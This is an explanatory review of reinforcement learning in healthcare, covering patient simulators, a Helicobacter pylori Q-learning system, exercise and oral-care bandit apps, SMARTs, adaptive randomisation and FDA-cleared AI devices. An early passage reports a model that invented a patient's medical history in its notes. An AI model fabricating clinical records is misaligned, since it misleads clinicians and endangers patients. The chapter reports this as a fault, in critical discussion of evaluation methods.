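Researchers can use a simulator to test whether an agent uncovers a hidden fact and identifies the illness in the script, and whether it does so more often than another agent facing the same patients. They can include rare emergencies without putting anyone at risk, and repeat the test after every change to the model. These tests are valuable for a skill such as taking a medical history, and doctors judged nearly all of the simulated conversations realistic.

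But a simulator cannot show how often such cases occur in a real clinic. The ResidencyRL scripts draw evenly from 81 reasons for seeking care, so travel advice comes up about as often as high blood pressure. Many scripts also reward persistent questioning, and the typical interview grew from 18 to 23 turns during training. An agent that learns from these cases may ask too many questions, or suspect rare conditions too readily, with ordinary patients.

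One published case shows why the time spent on extra questions matters. A simulated patient had signs of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. The original model sent him to an emergency department after a very short exchange, then invented a medical history in its notes. The trained agent spent about ten turns collecting his actual history before sending him there. A reviewing doctor preferred the longer interview, and the invented history was a serious fault. But the script fixed the patient's condition in advance, so the simulation left out the risk of a stroke during the longer interview.

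The simulator also does not model what treatment does to the patient. The grader compares the plan with the script and with its own medical knowledge, so an agent can earn full marks for a treatment that would fail. Gemini models wrote the scripts, played the patients and graded the results, so a medical error common to these models could go unnoticed at every stage. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that prospective studies with real patients are still necessary.

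### An infection that a test can confirm is gone

*Helicobacter pylori* is a stomach bacterium that causes ulcers and most stomach cancers. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and an acid-reducing drug, and a breath or stool test some weeks later can show whether it is gone. This gives a learner a biological result from real patients that, unusually for medicine, is nearly yes-or-no, arrives fairly soon and depends strongly on the treatment.

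Higgins, Nyssen and colleagues (2025), in *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician*, trained a system on 38,049 patients in a European registry. It chooses among 23 treatments using characteristics such as age, region, allergies and other medication. The reward is 1 if the treatment eradicated the infection and −1 if it did not. Each patient has only one decision, so there is no later state to value and the Q-learning target is simply the reward:

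$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r$$

In effect, the system predicts how well each treatment would work for a patient and recommends the one with the highest score.

The infection cleared in 94.1% of the 2,988 patients whose doctors chose the treatment the system recommended, compared with 88.1% of the other 35,061. In a second group of 7,186 patients, only 128 received the recommended treatment. The infection cleared in 92.8% of them and 87.4% of the rest, which amounts to about seven fewer failures than expected among the 128.

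These are associations, and the patients or their doctors may have differed in other ways. The comparison also does not show that personalised recommendations helped. The system consistently favoured four-drug treatments over the older three-drug ones, as current guidelines do. Patients whose treatment matched its recommendations may have done better simply because they received a newer combination. Testing whether personalisation helps would require comparing the system with a rule that gives everyone the best standard treatment they can safely take.

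Higgins and colleagues also included only patients who had completed their treatment. If some patients stopped taking a combination because of its side effects, excluding them makes it look more effective than it would be in practice. The reward also leaves out side effects, so it does not favor treatments that are easier to tolerate.

A randomised trial could show fairly easily whether following the system's advice raises the eradication rate. About 400 patients in each group would be enough to detect a rise from the registry's overall rate of 88.6% to 94.1%, far fewer than in the earlier sepsis example. Higgins and colleagues call for a prospective study and say their results do not necessarily show that the system is better than doctors.

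Even a successful trial of this kind would not measure all of the benefit to patients. Eradicating the infection benefits them directly by healing ulcers and preventing their return. But if the damage is already irreversible, stomach cancer may develop even after the bacteria are gone. The system would receive the same reward for treating such a patient as for treating someone early enough to prevent the cancer.

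## Learning while patients are being treated

A system that learns during treatment can avoid confounding by indication if it makes its choices partly at random and records the probabilities. For example, if an app sends a reminder with probability 0.7 to everyone in the same recorded state, a difference in what people do next between those who received it and those who didn't is good evidence of the reminder's effect.

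Known probabilities also make it easier to evaluate other policies later. Researchers don't have to estimate how often doctors would have chosen each treatment, and they can keep the importance weights small by never letting a probability get close to zero. If every option has a probability of at least 0.1, no single decision gets a weight above 10.

When a system learns during treatment, some people receive an option that looks worse on the evidence available at the time. This matters little for a phone notification, but random vasopressor doses could kill patients in septic shock. Much of the research on live learning therefore involves phone apps that encourage healthy behaviour.

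### A contextual bandit, step by step

A contextual bandit bases each choice on a person's current situation but, like other bandits, ignores how that choice affects later rewards. Many such systems use Thompson sampling, which picks each option with a probability equal to the chance that the option is best. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 with medical treatments in mind.

Suppose an app sends one reminder a day, in the morning or the evening, and receives a reward of 1 if the person then goes for a walk. Among people who were inactive the day before, three of five morning reminders and one of five evening reminders have led to a walk. If the app started by treating every success rate as equally plausible, its estimate of the success rate is now a Beta(4, 3) distribution for morning reminders and a Beta(2, 5) distribution for evening reminders.

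To choose the next reminder, the app draws one plausible success rate from each distribution, say 0.52 for the morning and 0.31 for the evening, and sends the reminder with the higher draw. The morning draw is higher 88% of the time, which is also the probability that morning reminders really are better. The app then observes whether the person walks, and updates the distribution for the reminder it sent:

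| Reminder sent | Result | Chance of a morning reminder next time |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Walk | 92% |
| Morning | No walk | 82% |
| Evening | Walk | 79% |
| Evening | No walk | 91% |

An app that always sent the type of reminder with the better record would stop sending evening reminders, so it would collect no more data to show whether the first five had done poorly by chance. With Thompson sampling, evening reminders become rare only as the evidence against them grows. Real systems have too many possible situations to keep separate counts for each, so they usually fit one regression model that covers them all.

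### The PEARL exercise trial

In November 2026, Lee, Hegde and colleagues from Google, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere published *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, which describes PEARL, one of the largest trials of a contextual bandit in health. They randomly assigned 13,463 American Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. All had reported averaging fewer than 8,000 steps a day.

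The control group received no study messages. The other three groups received one message a day from the same library, which covered six themes, in the morning or afternoon. For one group, the app picked the theme and time at random. For another, it followed fixed rules based on a survey of each person's barriers to exercise. For the last group, a bandit chose among the 12 combinations of theme and time, using this reward:

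$$r=\frac{y-y_0}{y_0}$$

Here *y* is the number of steps in the 24 hours after the message and *y*₀ is the person's usual number before the study. If someone usually takes 5,000 steps and takes 5,500 after a message, the reward is 0.1.

PEARL's algorithm sent the message with the highest predicted reward on some days and a random one on the others, rather than using Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues set the number that controls this split at 0.7 or 0.8, but they define it in two incompatible ways, so it is unclear whether most messages were chosen by the model or at random.

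The table shows how many more steps a day the bandit group gained, compared with each of the other groups:

| Comparison group | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Messages based on the survey | 238 | 135 |

All three differences were statistically significant in the first month, but only the difference from the group without messages was significant in the second. The researchers had chosen four month-2 comparisons in advance as the main test. That comparison was not among them, and none of the four was significant. The results consistently favour the bandit, but the trial did not establish that it works better than random messages over two months.

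People who received no messages also added 390 steps a day in the first month, more than half of the 676 that the bandit group added. Without a control group, the whole increase of 676 would have looked like an effect of the app.

The analysis covered only 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled, mainly because many withdrew or had too little step data. It included 55% of the control group and 59% of the bandit group. If the messages encouraged some people to keep wearing their Fitbits, the remaining groups may no longer be strictly comparable.

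### A one-day reward for a distant goal

Lee and colleagues cite research linking modest increases in daily steps to lower risks of heart disease and death. But healthier people find it easier to walk, so some of that link may be due to confounding. Steps are a plausible surrogate endpoint, but PEARL did not measure illness and ended after two months.

Testing the app's effect on illness directly would be extremely difficult. If 1% of users would otherwise have a heart attack within five years and the app prevented one in twenty of these, a trial would need about 600,000 people in each group, by the same formula as in the earlier example of two doses. A developer who wants an algorithm to learn within weeks has little choice but to reward it for something other than preventing illness.

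A one-day reward can also favour messages that only change when people exercise. If a message on Saturday persuades someone to take Sunday's walk a day early, the reward goes up for Saturday's message and down for Sunday's. Lee and colleagues make a similar criticism of their own reward. It did not account for whether people would stay engaged, so the algorithm was not trained to prefer messages that built a lasting habit. They suggest this may explain why the benefit shrank in the second month.

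That explanation is reasonable, but the bandit's advantage over the control group may not have shrunk. The estimates of 296 and 210 steps each have a margin of error of about 160, and a separate analysis of the daily data found no clear decline (*p* = 0.70). *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) finds that such apps often reward short-term behaviour and treats their effect on lasting health as a separate question.

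### Messages that wear out

People may respond less to a message if they have already received many. HeartSteps, an app that suggests physical activity suited to the moment, provided early evidence of this. Researchers tested its first version in a micro-randomised trial, which randomises each decision for each person. Five times a day for 42 days, the app sent each of 37 sedentary adults a suggestion with probability 0.3. The suggestions had less effect as the study went on, and also when people had recently received many. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes how the researchers used these results to design the learning algorithm for the next version.

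Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, rewarded that algorithm with the logarithm of the number of steps in the 30 minutes after each decision. To account for later harm, they tracked a "dosage" of recent suggestions:

$$X_{t+1}=0.95\,X_t+\mathbb{1}[\text{suggestion sent since the last decision}]$$

With five decisions a day, the contribution of each suggestion halves in just under three days. The probability of sending another one is

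$$P\bigl(\Delta>\eta(X_t)\bigr)$$

where Δ is the uncertain immediate effect of the suggestion and η is the estimated loss of future reward from raising the dosage. Ordinary Thompson sampling sets η to zero. If the estimate of Δ is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the probability is 84% without the correction and 50% when η is also 0.2. The algorithm then limits the probability to between 10% and 80%, so that it keeps learning if a person's response changes.

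The correction was slow in an early pilot with eight people. One participant's response to the suggestions began to weaken around July 10, but the probability of sending them did not start to fall until about July 16. For another, the estimated effect dropped below zero, but the app still sent suggestions with a probability of 20% to 40%, which Liao and colleagues considered too high. Seven of the eight walked more than they had in their first week, before the suggestions began. But the pilot had no control group, and PEARL's control group also walked more without any messages.

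Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth, handles the problem with a penalty. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, start with a brushing score *Q*, which is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The reward is *Q* − *C*. The cost *C* applies only when the app sends a message:

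$$C=\xi_1\,\mathbb{1}[\bar B>111\text{ and }\bar A>0.5]+\xi_2\,\mathbb{1}[\bar A>0.8]$$

Here *B̄* is the person's average brushing score over the past week, and *Ā* is the share of brushing times in that week with a message, both weighted towards recent days. The first term applies to people who brush well and have received messages at about half of their brushing times. The second applies to anyone who has received them at about 80%. Trella and colleagues planned to set both ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100, so a message that triggers one of these penalties is worth sending only if it adds more than 100 points to the brushing score. Dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds, so the penalty almost rules out sending such a message.

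In simulations, the algorithm did worst when there was no penalty. But the simulated users became less responsive at exactly the thresholds used in the penalty, and the brushing records behind the simulation came from people who had received no messages. The result shows that the penalty helps if people tire of messages in the way the researchers assumed.

The researchers then ran Oralytics with 79 dental patients for 70 days each, with two decisions a day. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether the algorithm's apparent learning was real. Using a method from *Did we personalize?* (2023), they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in a particular situation. If the real trial's results looked like the simulated ones, the apparent learning was probably due to chance.

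The algorithm had apparently learned that evening prompts helped people who brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. The reruns supported this pattern, but not a similar one for morning prompts to poor brushers who had received more prompts. The researchers examined 16 situations, so one or two convincing patterns could still be due to chance.

### Weekly rewards

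ADAPT, the successor to HeartSteps, uses a reward more closely tied to lasting habits. The reward comes from weekly questions about how participants feel when they are physically active, because people who enjoy exercise tend to keep doing it. The algorithm makes 12 decisions for each weekly reward, which brings back the credit assignment problem.

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested the design before the trial with a simulator based on 28 earlier participants. A standard algorithm did no better than sending suggestions at random, even with an added shaping reward based on how useful participants found the app. It beat random sending only when the researchers also divided the weekly reward among the 12 decisions, using intermediate measurements such as the steps taken in the next four hours. Even then,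 the gain was small unless they made the simulated effects stronger than those in the earlier data.

### Adherence as the reward

Some developers base the reward on patients' adherence to treatment instead of their symptoms. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an app for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. The app recommends pelvic floor exercises and schedules for drinking and urinating. Symptoms commonly last 3 to 12 months and improve at different rates, so the researchers considered them unsuitable as a short-term reward. They based the reward on adherence and task completion instead, and subtracted points for abrupt changes to the programme and for recommendations close to safety limits.

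A reward for adherence arrives quickly and discourages plans that patients can't tolerate. It may also favour programmes that are too easy. If patients complete 95% of five-minute exercise sessions and 60% of 20-minute sessions, the reward favours the shorter ones even if the longer ones work better. Clinicians can review and change the app's recommendations, which reduces this risk. The algorithm learned from past records instead of experimenting on patients, so it lacked the benefit of randomisation.

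In a pilot with 16 men, the median number of leaks fell from seven a day to four over three months. The pilot had no control group, and eleven of the men had started within three months of surgery, when many would have improved anyway. Fan and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

### Trials that randomise more than once

Doctors often need to know what to try first and what to do if it fails. A sequential multiple-assignment randomised trial (SMART) randomises patients at each of these decisions. William Pelham and colleagues used this design in a 2016 trial of 146 children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. They randomly assigned each child to start with low-dose medication or behavioural therapy. If a child needed more help, the researchers randomly chose whether to intensify the first treatment or add the other. The children who started with therapy broke fewer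 classroom rules.

Suppose a SMART assigns 200 patients to treatment A and 200 to treatment B, and half of each group respond. The researchers then randomly assign the 100 patients for whom A failed to a higher dose or a switch, 50 to each. To evaluate the strategy "start with A, and switch if it fails", they use the 100 patients who responded to A and the 50 who switched. The responders had a one in two chance of being treated as the strategy requires, so each gets a weight of 2. The patients who switched had a one in four chance, so each gets a weight of 4. The effective sample size is 133, or a third of the trial's patients, which is a far larger share than the sepsis studies could use of theirs.

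A SMART becomes impractical with many decisions. With two options at each of 18 steps, only one patient in 262,144 would follow any particular sequence. The design can therefore compare a few treatment strategies, but it can't search for the best dose every four hours.

Late outcomes don't disrupt a SMART's random assignments, because the probabilities stay the same throughout. But researchers still have to decide early whether the first treatment has failed. If they judge an antidepressant after four weeks and some patients need eight, they will switch those patients off a drug that was about to work.

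### Response-adaptive randomisation

In response-adaptive randomisation, researchers give later patients a higher chance of receiving whichever treatment has done better. Thompson sampling is one way to set the probabilities. The aim is to learn which treatment is better while giving fewer people the worse one.

Robert Bartlett and colleagues used such a method in a 1985 trial of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for newborn babies with severe lung failure. All eleven babies who received ECMO survived, and the only baby who received conventional treatment died. Many doctors were unwilling to rely on a comparison with one baby. A British trial published in 1996 assigned 185 babies to the two treatments in equal proportions, and 30 of 93 died with ECMO, compared with 54 of 92 without it. The adaptive trial had favoured the better treatment, but because its evidence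 was weak, later babies were still given the worse one.

Uneven groups reduce a trial's statistical power. In the earlier example of two doses, a trial with equal groups needs about 12,000 patients, while one that gives 80% of patients the better dose needs about 19,000. Only about 3,900 patients in the uneven trial receive the worse dose, compared with 6,000 in the equal trial, but everyone outside the trial waits longer for the answer. The reduction also depends on giving most patients the better dose from the start.

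The case for adaptation is stronger when a trial compares several treatments, because researchers can assign fewer new patients to the poor ones while keeping a fixed share on usual care for comparison. REMAP-CAP, an international trial in intensive care, used adaptive randomisation to test several COVID-19 treatments at once. Its main outcome was the number of days without organ support over three weeks, with death ranked as the worst result, so the trial could adapt sooner than one based on 90-day survival.

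Late outcomes can remove the benefit of adaptation altogether. A trial that needs 600 patients and enrols 10 a day will have assigned everyone after 60 days, before any patient's 90-day survival can be confirmed. Adapting to early deaths or to a surrogate endpoint would be faster, but both can mislead for the reasons given earlier.

Drift over time is another problem. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and survival rises from 70% among the first 500 patients to 80% among the next 500 because the later patients are less ill. The trial splits the first 500 equally between treatments A and B, then happens to favour A and gives it to 80% of the rest. Overall, 76% survive on A and 73% on B. The difference disappears if researchers compare patients only with others from the same period, which is easy because enrolment dates are always recorded. Slow drift within each period can still leave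 some bias.

Supporters of adaptive randomisation argue that it is wrong to keep assigning half of all patients to a treatment that is doing badly. Critics reply that evidence strong enough to change the odds of assignment may be too strong to justify randomising at all, and that patients who enrol early take more of the risk. The best reply to the critics is that early results are often wrong, so acting on them gradually is a reasonable compromise. This argument is stronger when outcomes arrive quickly and treatment effects are large. But ethical trials randomise only among treatments that doctors consider acceptable, and in intensive care the differences between those are often small, in which case equal groups will usually give a clearer answer.

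### Devices without outcome data

All these methods depend on someone recording what happened to the patients, which is rare even for AI products already on sale. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI-enabled device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, although their table classes four of these trials as retrospective. Twelve devices had results in the trial registry.

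The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate in 28 of the 34 trials, and a measure such as workflow efficiency in three. Only three trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they probably missed some. A separate count in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also found that few devices had data from randomised trials (six of 691).

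About 78% of the 1,357 devices are for radiology. A more accurate scan helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of benefit. Most of the devices reached the market through a pathway that requires "substantial equivalence" to an existing product, so their makers could start selling them without finding out whether patients did better.
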